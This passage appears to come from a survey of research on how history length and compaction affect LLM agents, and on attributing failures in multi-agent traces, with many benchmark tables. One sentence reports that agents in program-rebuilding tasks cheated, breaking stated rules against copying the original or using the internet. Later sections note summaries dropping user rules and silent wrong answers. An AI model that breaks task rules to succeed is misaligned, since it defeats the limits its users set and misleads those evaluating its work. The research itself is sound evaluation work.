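| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

In these runs, the agents mostly failed by giving up or submitting an answer they doubted, long before the context window was full. Xia and colleagues call these two outcomes inconclusive search failures. No run ended because the agent ran out of context or turns, and Qwen3.5 made only 21.7 tool calls on average.

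The same failures were common even among unsuccessful runs on questions that the model answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. In those runs, the model stopped too soon on questions it could answer. An agent may also search longer on a hard question and reasonably give up when it can't find the answer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The contents of the history seem to matter as well as its length. A judge model labelled each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning it had failed repeatedly or was making no progress. Runs with more struggling were more likely to end inconclusively than others of similar length, and longer runs were more likely to do so than shorter ones with a similar amount of struggling. These are only correlations, because an especially awkward search could cause both the struggling and the inconclusive ending.

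The researchers prompted agents up to twice to continue after they had given up or submitted an uncertain wrong answer, but this barely helped. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the rate of inconclusive failures fell from 58.2% to 57.8%, and for Qwen3.5 from 53.4% to 53.0%. The prompt left all the failed attempts in the history, so the researchers next tested removing some of them.

### Seven ways to shorten the history

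Xia and colleagues compared seven methods of three kinds. Compaction replaces the history with a summary. Trimming deletes only old tool results. Isolation gives part of the work to a sub-agent with its own history.

Of the three compaction methods, one summarises the history when it reaches a set length, one does so after every ten turns, and one does so when the agent has struggled in at least half of its last ten turns. Of the trimming methods, "discard" deletes every tool result but the last once the history reaches the set length. "Keep latest" always keeps the last three turns whole and deletes older tool results. The third trimming method adds a summary to "keep latest" when the history gets too long. The isolation method is FoldAgent, in which the main agent decides when to call a sub-agent and what to ask of it.

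These are the results on BrowseComp, where the set length was 32,000 tokens:

| Method | Qwen3.5, accuracy | Qwen3.5, tool calls | GLM-4.7, accuracy | GLM-4.7, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 33.8% | 27.7 |
| Summary by length | 46.6% | 57.7 | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Summary by turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 44.0% | 65.3 |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8% | 53.4 | 46.8% | 58.6 |
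| Discard | 44.6% | 40.8 | 46.0% | 46.3 |
| Keep latest | 43.8% | 40.5 | 42.0% | 50.3 |
| Keep latest, with summary | 48.2% | 46.8 | 44.6% | 50.1 |
| Sub-agents (FoldAgent) | 54.0% | 57.4 | 44.0% | 65.8 |

Every method raised accuracy by at least eight points, as the length explanation predicts, and also led the agent to search much more. With sub-agents, Qwen3.5 answered 19 more questions per hundred correctly and made about 188 extra tool calls for each additional correct answer.

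Shortening the history changed how runs failed more than how often they failed. When Qwen3.5 summarised at 32,000 tokens, inconclusive failures fell from 53.4% of runs to 2.4%, but 38.0% of runs ended without any answer. Waiting until 64,000 tokens left accuracy almost unchanged, at 45.0%, and saved 16 tool calls per question. A developer on a budget would probably choose the higher threshold, since the lower one mostly added unproductive searches.

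Xia and colleagues therefore describe these methods as ways to make an agent use more computation on a question. To test whether extra computation was enough without a shorter history, they ran the ordinary agent eight times, dropped the runs that gave up or expressed doubt, and took a majority vote. Qwen3.5 scored 62.3% on BrowseComp this way, and 52.7% without the filter. With the number of tool calls held equal, the best history-shortening method beat repeated runs on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, repeated runs did as well or better. So shortening the history seems to help beyond adding computation on questions where agents tend to stop early.

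Sub-agents suit some models much better than others. They were the best method for Qwen3.5, averaging 64.9% across the three benchmarks, and they raised GLM-5.0's BrowseComp score from 44.6% to 60.0%. For GLM-4.7 they had the lowest average of the seven methods, at 57.5%, though the model did worse with the full history, at 51.8%. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' general ability as agents. This is plausible because a main agent that uses sub-agents must, like a planner, choose what to hand over and ask for it clearly, while the other methods don't require the model to make any decisions.

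### History from other tasks

In a search, a longer history usually means more steps as well as more text. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, added text without adding steps to the task. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, the second of which depended on the first. An agent might first look for hotels near a certain airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the history reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

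Success rates fell from 40–50% without the insertions to less than 10% in the worst cases. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while the reasoning model o4-mini dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%. Agents often kept repeating a failed action until they reached the step limit. Many carried on with the last unrelated task instead of the assigned one, for example searching Yelp for restaurants when they should have been finding a map of a theme park.

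Besides lengthening the history, the researchers left the browser on the last unrelated website, so the agent had to work out from its history where to go. Without the insertions, it was already on the right website. Across the different lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of its runs. Some of the drop therefore comes from having to find the way back, which would be a problem even with a fairly short history.

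In one remedy, the model wrote a summary before each step of whatever in the history was relevant to the current task. The harness added this summary to the existing text, which made the history slightly longer. Success at 150,000 tokens improved modestly for three of the four models. Repeating relevant facts at the end of a long history can evidently help even if nothing is deleted.

The models in that study are old, but stronger ones show a milder form of the same problem. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 software bugs to fix in a single session. Each bug started from its own version of the code, so a mistake in one fix didn't carry over into the next bug's code. The researchers compared each result with the result for the same bug in a fresh session.

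With a 200,000-token window and summaries when it filled up, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as in fresh sessions. With a million-token window, which let the agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, every model did worse. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its fresh-session score, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1. The bugs still required the same work, so a greater number of dependent steps can't easily explain the drop.

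The agents also put less effort into tasks in long sessions, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens than in fresh sessions across this test and another with a simulated smartphone. On the smartphone tasks, the reduction began with the second task, long before the context window was full. Some of this reduction was sensible, because an agent that already knows a program needn't explore it again. But agents also reused their mistakes. One wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, then used it in later tasks without checking whether there were more.

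### When a shorter history makes things worse

Mittal (2026) found the opposite effect in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* and concluded that the number of steps causes the decline. The study analysed 10,664 runs with nine models. In three of its four kinds of task, the agent receives a series of operations and has to keep several account balances up to date, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string of text.

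The agent received the operations in one of three ways. In the natural version, they arrived one at a time and the agent could see the whole history. The compressed version had the same operations and the same number of turns, but the harness kept only recent history and a record of the current state. In the padded version, all the operations arrived in a single message.

The natural version gave the best results at every length from 2 to 32 steps. Mittal measures the decline by the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds fell by about 36% in the natural version and by half in the compressed one. At these rates, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time at two steps would succeed about 61% of the time at 32 steps with the natural version's full history and 36% with the compressed one. The padded version declined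 about as fast as the natural one but started lower, so the back-and-forth of a conversation doesn't seem to cause the decline.

This result is a good warning against cutting old messages just to save money, but it is weaker evidence that length is harmless. In the balances task, every earlier operation affects the answer, so there is little clutter to remove. Mittal also acknowledges that the compressed version removes the agent's own earlier reasoning. A series of 32 short operations probably produces far less text than a long web search, so an agent that needs its notes in this task could still do worse in another with 100,000 tokens of failed searches in its history.

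The fourth task is closer to an agent's ordinary work, though Mittal didn't use it to compare history lengths. The agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool, and each call reveals where to go next. This table gives the percentage of successful runs, with the models that did best at eight steps first:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
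| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mittal writes that eight of the nine models had perfect or near-perfect scores for two steps, but the table shows seven. All the values are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each came from about 15 runs, so small differences may be due to chance. Most of these models are also old or small. When Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5 on a simpler task of looking up numbers and adding them, it completed more than 2,100 steps in a single response. The collapse within 16 steps in Mittal's tests is therefore a poor guide to how current agents perform.

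Mittal reports that $r^H$ fit the decline better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. On the hidden chain, though, the strongest models' success rates fell faster than the formula predicts. Doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, so Qwen2.5 72B's rate should have fallen from 87% at 8 steps to 76% at 16, but it fell to 13%. Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. A constant $r$ can't produce that fall, but context rot could, as could earlier mistakes that make later steps wrong.

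The study's projected success rates should not be used for planning. Mittal takes an average $r$ of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps, the length assumed for GAIA, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The projection for 100 steps is 24%, while $0.61^{100}$ is practically zero. The projected figures might be averages of separate predictions for each model and task. For example, one model with $r = 1$ and another with $r = 0.22$ have an average $r$ of 0.61, and their average success at eight steps is 50%. Even then, the 42% would average tasks that models nearly always complete with tasks they nearly always fail, so it would be little help in predicting how a particular agent will do.

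### Why the results differ

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the explanations. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning or other knowledge. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong.

Even when the history contained only correct answers, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a longer history did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more wrong answers. Models appear to treat their own mistakes as a pattern to continue, and larger models did this at least as much as smaller ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not continue the pattern. It's still unclear whether reasoning protects models doing web research, since all four of Xia and colleagues'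 models reasoned at every step and still gave up more often after a run of failures.

The number of dependent steps also affects performance. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on web applications that needed a chain of repairs, each depending on earlier ones. Most of the growth in context length came within the first four repairs, but success kept falling after that. Among runs with contexts of similar length, success also fell as the number of repairs rose, so shortening the history wouldn't have prevented that decline.

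So both explanations are partly right, and they seem to conflict mostly because the studies removed different things. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it matters whether agents can recover what was removed. The study had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and varied how early the harness replaced the history with a summary. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, doing this at 160,000 rather than 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference. These agents kept their work in files, so they could reread whatever the summary had left out.

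| Study | What the shortening removed | Whether the agent could get it back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Old search results and failed attempts | Yes, by searching again | Higher accuracy, many more tool calls |
| Froger and colleagues, 200,000 tokens instead of a million | Text mostly from earlier, separate bugs | Partly, from files and summaries | Higher accuracy |
| Froger and colleagues, 32,000 tokens instead of 200,000 | Details of the current smartphone task | Often only by repeating work | 2 to 12 points lower |
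| Mittal | Earlier operations and reasoning | Only what the record of the state contained | Faster decline |
| Salle and colleagues | The history of a project kept in files | Mostly, from the files | No clear change for two models |

For the Eastmere run, this suggests deleting the unhelpful search results and keeping the address of the page that gave the population, so the agent can reopen it.

Two results don't fit this pattern. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers when it summarised at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more, though it had the same kind of files. *EdgeBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though both versions could keep notes in files. Each EdgeBench run builds up experience on one task, which may be why the extra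 history helped there but hurt in Froger and colleagues' sessions of separate bugs.

### How compaction fails

Sometimes the software fails to produce a summary. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained an agent to work in a computer terminal for more than 300 turns. In one training campaign, the software requested summaries of a length that didn't match the space available in the context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The software then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits.

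Training continued as if nothing were wrong, still producing runs and scores. An engineer who saw only the longer runs might have thought the agents were being more thorough, or penalised them for taking too long, but neither response would have fixed the summaries. Yang and colleagues recommend checking what information the agent still has after each compaction and whether it repeats work whose results it has lost. Repeated work does not always mean that results were lost, though, because agents with very long histories also repeat work. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cite a study of programming agents that increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls as their conversations grew.

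A well-written summary can also leave out the rules. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding tasks, the first message forbade the agent to copy the original program, use the internet, or build on the original instead of writing its own version. Although the summary instructions specifically asked for constraints to be kept, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules on average, and the tenth about two. The number dropped per summary varied widely by model, with 0.51 for Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4, and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

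Once a summary omits a rule, the next one omits it too. The loss may not affect the score, since an agent can rebuild a program without remembering that it is not allowed to use the internet. But in Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and they did not find that losing the rules caused it.

The same thing happens to instructions from real users. In 44 recorded coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can often recover a required feature from the code it has written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation. The obvious remedy is to have the harness copy the user's instructions word for word into every new context.

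More elaborate summaries aren't always better. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult, but this did not beat an ordinary summary, and it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing papers from 0.38 to about 0.24. Having the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries did no clear harm to Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43. The paper-reproduction test used only three papers, with two runs of each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a cheaper summariser may not work with every model.

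Summaries can also mix the agent's plans with its findings. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't tell its own plan from a fact established by a tool. The proposed remedy splits the summary into entries, compares each with the tool results and the previous summary, and deletes those that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations. This should help against invented progress, but it wouldn't catch the Eastmere mistake if the entry gave the right number from the wrong page.

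The most direct test of a summary is whether an agent can finish the job with it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes long runs that succeeded, compacts the history partway through and has the agent continue from there. A summary that reads well but lacks a file path would fail this test, though someone judging the summary alone could easily miss the omission.

### Letting the agent choose when to compact

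A fixed threshold can trigger a summary just as the agent is putting several facts together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, give an example from BrowseComp in which the agent had to establish four facts before it could name a mushroom. A badly timed summary erased facts the agent had already verified, and the agent guessed "morel mushroom" instead of "Medusa mushroom".

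Their system, SelfCompact, lets the model decide when to compact its history. At regular intervals, the harness appends to the history a short set of criteria and a question about whether to compact. The model should compact if it has finished a part of the task or is close to an answer, and carry on if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It has to quote evidence from the history for its decision. If it carries on, the harness removes the question and the reply. Otherwise the model writes a summary, and the next step starts from the original task and that summary. The extra question adds little computation because the rest of the history is already cached.

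Li and colleagues tested three models on 150 questions from each of three search benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy and cost per question. The three fixed methods acted when the history filled 30% of the window.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 36.6%, $0.13 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 48.9%, $0.25 |
| Fixed summary | 41.5%, $0.05 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 54.7%, $0.14 |
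| Delete everything | 38.2%, $0.03 | 57.5%, $0.04 | 52.1%, $0.09 |
| Keep the last three turns | 41.2%, $0.04 | 59.6%, $0.06 | 55.4%, $0.10 |
| SelfCompact | 46.4%, $0.07 | 63.9%, $0.08 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

SelfCompact was the most accurate for all three models and cost about half as much as keeping the full history. According to the paper's abstract, it is also far cheaper than fixed summaries, but in these results it cost more than they did with two models and only slightly less with the third.

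The written criteria account for the improvement. When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise at any point but had no criteria, its accuracy was 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed schedule. Without the criteria, models tended to summarise at unhelpful moments or hardly at all. Li and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, and suggest that stronger closed models may time their summaries well without criteria.

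Badly timed summaries also lower accuracy on mathematics problems. With a small Qwen3 model and a fixed summary schedule, 2,495 summaries were followed by a change between a right and a wrong answer, and 40.4% of those changes went from right to wrong. If the software had skipped every summary when the current answer was correct, accuracy would have risen from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real system can apply that rule, because it would have to know the answer, but the gap shows how much accuracy could improve with better timing.

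It is less clear what an agent should do when it is stuck. SelfCompact has the agent keep its history, whereas one of Xia and colleagues' methods compacts the history at that point and did about as well as compacting at a fixed length. The two studies used different harnesses and mostly different models. A direct comparison would need to separate agents that are stuck because they have forgotten something from agents that keep returning to the same failed idea. A summary could help an agent that keeps returning to a failed idea, provided it noted which idea had failed, but would probably make things worse for one that has forgotten something.

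Developers can also train agents to manage their histories. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model both to do the task and to write the summaries it continues from. *RECAP* (2026) points out that this is difficult because the only reward comes at the end of the run, when the effect of one summary has mixed with the effects of many later actions.

Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on groups of six tasks that followed about 100,000 tokens of earlier history, and based the reward for each task partly on how later ones turned out. On the software bugs, which were not part of the training, this model scored 6.0 points lower in long sessions than in fresh ones, compared with a drop of 21.9 points for the same model trained on single tasks. Both wrote much less in long sessions, but the model trained on groups of tasks used an average of 2.7 turns per bug to run tests, compared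 with about 1.1 for the other.

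## Finding out afterwards which step caused a failure

When a long run ends in a wrong answer, a developer has to find out whether a summary left out a fact, the assistant misread a page or the planner gave a bad instruction, because each needs a different fix. Auditing a run means establishing what happened, what information each agent had when it acted, and which step was decisive. Failure attribution is the search for that step and the agent responsible for it. It is harder than classifying the failure by type, as with the MAST taxonomy, because a run can contain many mistakes, only one or two of which matter.

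### The decisive step

An auditor who stops at the first visible mistake will often blame the wrong step. An agent may misspell a search term, get no results and search again, which only delays the run. A more serious mistake can also be harmless for a while if a later agent has the job of catching it.

Chen and colleagues built a collection of failed runs called TraceElephant. They define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable:

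$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 5, and a verifier responsible for catching invented facts approves it at step 7. The run could still have succeeded after step 5, so Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier at step 7. Taken literally, the formula would seldom pick an early step, because some later agent could nearly always reopen the source. Annotators therefore have to know which agent was supposed to check what.

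Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a different test. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from correcting agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The error is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several errors pass this test, the earliest is the decisive one. Correcting the invented fact at step 5 would have prevented the failure, so by this definition step 5 is decisive and the verifier is not blamed.

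The same disagreement would arise in the run about Eastmere's water losses if a verifier with instructions to check every figure against its source approved the population of 120,000 that the assistant took from the page about Eastmere District. Under one definition, the assistant's note at step 3 caused the failure, and under the other, the verifier did. A developer would want to know about both. But a program that names step 3 would be right by one benchmark's rules and wrong by the other's, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

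### Who&When and the first automatic attempts

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. One system is Magentic-One, and the rest are teams that the program Captain-Agent assembled for individual questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or almost half an hour per failure. To judge a single browsing step, an expert might have to visit the website to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed those labels until they agreed.

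The researchers asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. The table averages the results over both kinds of system and over runs with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | What the model reads | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One more step at a time, until it finds a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
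| Binary search | Whichever half it thinks contains the mistake, repeatedly | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% and 14.2% that later papers often quote together come from different methods. The best score for identifying the step that caused a failure was less than three percentage points above guessing, and in the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero. The methods did better at finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified WebSurfer, the browsing agent, as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, which is enough for a developer to know where to start.

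These scores date from May 2025. Much newer models find the step that caused the failure far more often, but still in only about half of the easier logs.

### What a full trace adds

Because inputs are missing from Who&When, at least 21% of its failures cannot be attributed reliably. To capture such inputs, Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each system and its model that copied every request and response without changing the agents. They collected 380 runs and kept the 220 that failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent.

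Each trace has two parts. The first describes the system: the task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the design and code that connect them. The second records the input and output of every step and, if the agent called a tool, the tool's name, inputs and raw result, and whether the call succeeded. Each trace also comes with a runnable copy of the system, so a researcher can replay the run.

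Three experts labelled these failures too. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion. A program's choice of step may therefore be defensible even when it differs from the experts' choice, and no method should be expected to match their labels 100% of the time.

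In the main tests, GPT-4o acted as an agent that could list all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit a verdict. The researchers then removed parts of the trace.

| What GPT-4o could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
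| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the rise from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. The absolute rise is 13 percentage points. The agents' inputs are the most useful records for finding the step that caused a failure. In the Eastmere run, the planner's outputs would show that it divided by 120,000, but only its input would show whether the word "District" was in its history, and so whether it overlooked the word or never received it.

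In these tests, GPT-4o also had the correct answer to each task or, for SWE-Agent, the software test results. Without them, its accuracy with a full trace fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step. This is closer to auditing a system in real use, where the correct answer isn't available.

Accuracy also depended heavily on when the decisive step occurred. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% for steps in the first third of the run, 19% in the second and 52% in the last. But most of the system's decisive steps came early, often when the Orchestrator planned the task and assigned the work.

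### Replaying the run

A researcher can test whether a step was decisive by correcting the suspected mistake and replaying the run to see whether it succeeds. Chen and colleagues use a more limited replay. The model first proposes up to three suspect steps and describes what each should have produced. The software then reruns the system, changes the input at the suspected step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps go as expected. It doesn't continue to the end of the task, because later chance events and other design faults could still make the run fail.

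This can confirm that a step was faulty, but not that it determined the outcome. The gain of three percentage points is also only about seven of the 220 runs.

A replay also needs a control, because an agent may do better the second time by luck. *MASIF* repeated failed runs from the same point, once with the suspected error left in place and once with it corrected. On GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without the correction and 49.4% with it, a difference too small to rule out chance. Without the control, the correction might have appeared to rescue about half of the failed runs.

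### Runs that fail without an error message

An audit starts only if someone knows that the run failed. A conventional program often stops with an error at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can instead continue after an early bad decision and deliver a wrong result many steps later. In such a silent failure, the run ends normally and the answer looks usable.

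*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 75.17% of the failures in its experiments as silent. The experiments used small models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the share may differ for the strongest current models.

| What the system returned | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| An incomplete or vague answer | 47.61% |
| A wrong fact or name | 27.66% |
| An empty answer | 15.96% |
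| A software error | 6.38% |
| Nothing before the time limit | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

The first two rows make up the silent failures, apart from a small rounding difference. Only the second row contains confident wrong answers, like 5,000 litres for Eastmere. A user may well notice an incomplete answer, so 75% is probably too high an estimate of how often a failure would deceive someone.

Models also differ in how they fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain, while GPT-4o mini tended to give a complete answer that contained a wrong fact. A developer who counts only visible errors could therefore conclude that GPT-4o mini was more reliable.

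Automatic judges solve only part of the problem. Ma and colleagues gave three models the final response and the correct answer and had them classify each failure. When one system's response was an apology that its tools couldn't answer the question, one judge classified it as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. A judge that sees only the text can also miss a failure. If a system keeps reviewing a correct answer until it runs out of time, a judge may count the run as a success because the correct answer is in the record.

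Something similar happened in Plan-and-Execute, where one agent carries out the steps and another, the replanner, decides what to do next. The executor repeatedly found the correct answer, but the replanner kept rejecting it until the run timed out. The trace ends with a timeout, but the useful fix is to the replanner.

Finding an error in a failed run's trace is weak evidence about why the run failed, because successful runs often contain errors too. *MASIF* counted what it calls implicit failures, local errors that did not individually determine the outcome. A model acting as judge found at least one in 54.3% of 258 successful runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones. Failed tool calls and unsuitable actions were the most common types.

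Some of these errors may have mattered more than the label suggests. Correcting them in failed runs of MetaGPT raised the share that succeeded from 1.0% to 47.2%, and Who&When defines an error as decisive if correcting it makes the run succeed. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and the tasks were multiple-choice questions, so a "local" correction could have supplied much of the answer. On Magentic-One's longer web tasks, only 7.6% of failed runs succeeded after correction, compared with 2.7% after replaying the run without a correction.

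### What compaction does to the evidence

Compaction can ruin an audit even when it does the agent no harm. Suppose the harness compacts the Eastmere run after step 6, and the summary reads "Population of Eastmere: 120,000." The agent then finds the right volume of water and divides it correctly. If the trace keeps only the summary and the later steps, an auditor can discover that the population is wrong, but not how the mistake arose. At least three different histories would leave the same summary behind:

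| What happened before the summary | Decisive step | Useful repair |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant read the district's page and reported the number without the word "District" | The assistant's report | Require a place name with every figure |
| The assistant reported "Eastmere District" and the summary dropped the second word | The compaction | Change the instructions for summaries |
| The page itself gave the district's number as the town's | The choice of source | Check the figure against a second source |

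*TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the case of an agent that breaks a rule after a summary has dropped it. The final history can show only that the rule is missing, so an auditor has to reconstruct the history as it was before each compaction to find the summary that removed the rule.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary can also keep a fact but change how certain it sounds. If the summary turns "probably 120,000" into "120,000", compaction caused the error, and an auditor can find it only by checking the original text.

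A failure that occurs after an agent's history is compacted into a summary may have nothing to do with the compaction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises blaming the summary only if a different one could plausibly have changed the relevant decision. In its example, an agent recommends removing a wrapper, a piece of code that passes calls on to other code, although the original trace records that one service still uses it during a rollback. The developer revises the summary and runs the same task with both versions. If the agent keeps the wrapper when given the revised summary, the original summary was probably at fault. If the agent has the information about the rollback and still removes the wrapper, the problem lies elsewhere.

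Developers can keep this evidence by shortening only the agent's history and leaving the trace unchanged. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a design in which the software keeps an item exactly, summarises it, replaces it with a pointer or omits it from what the model reads. The original run stays in storage. Before restoring an item from a pointer, the software checks that the object and version are correct and the contents are unchanged. This would be enough to tell the three Eastmere histories apart. It can't reveal what is inside an encrypted summary like Codex's, though the trace would still hold everything the model read beforehand.

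### Newer ways to find the step

Long traces remain the main obstacle. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs. The decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of the runs. The paper's own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1%. RCTA organises the candidate steps and the instructions passed between agents before asking a model which step was decisive.

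Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, also reduce what the model has to read, by working backwards from the final answer:

1. The program keeps every step by the agent that gave the final answer.
2. It takes the last other agent to act and keeps those of its steps that connect to the answer, through a handover or through a number, name or quotation that appears in both places. It then follows shared content further back through that agent's work.
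3. It adds steps by the remaining agents only if they connect directly to a step it has already kept.
4. It replaces repeated passages with references, adds a short overview of the whole run, and asks a model once for the decisive step.

In the Eastmere run, the number 120,000 would connect the final division to the assistant's report and the page the report drew on. But the model can choose only from the steps the program kept, so the method can't find the decisive step if it has no recorded handover to later steps and shares no distinctive text with them.

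With GLM-5.3-Flash, CoLFA located the exact step that caused the failure in 23.6% of the LongRCA runs, using about 22,000 tokens per run. Giving the same model the whole log at once took 52,000 tokens and succeeded in 1.1% of the runs. Luo and colleagues report that CoLFA was the most accurate of the methods they compared, but they left out RCTA, which scored slightly higher (24.1%) with a different model. CoLFA's clearest advantage over the methods in that comparison is its low token use.

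The procedure used to find the faulty step can matter more than the model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each log all at once, it identified the correct step in only two of the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When. The same model identified it in 21 when used with RAFFLES, a method in which the model proposes a fault, then criticises and refines the proposal over several rounds.

### Reading the model's internal state

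*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026) suggests that models contain more information about the decisive step than appears in their written output. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested seven small open models with up to seven billion parameters. They recorded the numbers inside the model after it had read each step of a log, then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to pick out the decisive step from those numbers.

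With Qwen 7B, the probe found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of the runs by Captain-Agent's teams. Asking the same model directly found it in only 14.3%, even with the best of three ways of asking. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

The researchers also found a way to use some of this information in the model's answers. Certain attention heads, components that determine which earlier text the model draws on, tended to focus on the decisive step. Others strongly influenced the answer. The researchers passed a signal from the first group to the second, a technique they call grafting, which raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%.

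The model may not really know which step caused the failure. The probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model wasn't, so that training may explain part of the gap between them. The probe could also have learned what decisive steps in this benchmark tend to look like, even if the model hadn't worked out why the run failed. Grafting is better evidence that the model can use the information, but it also needed labelled runs to find the right heads.

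It is also unclear whether stronger models have the same gap. When Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, it found the step that caused the failure in 52.4% of the same runs, more than any probe on the small models. Developers can't probe a closed model like this one because they have no access to its internal state, but they could probe a small open model while it reads another system's trace.

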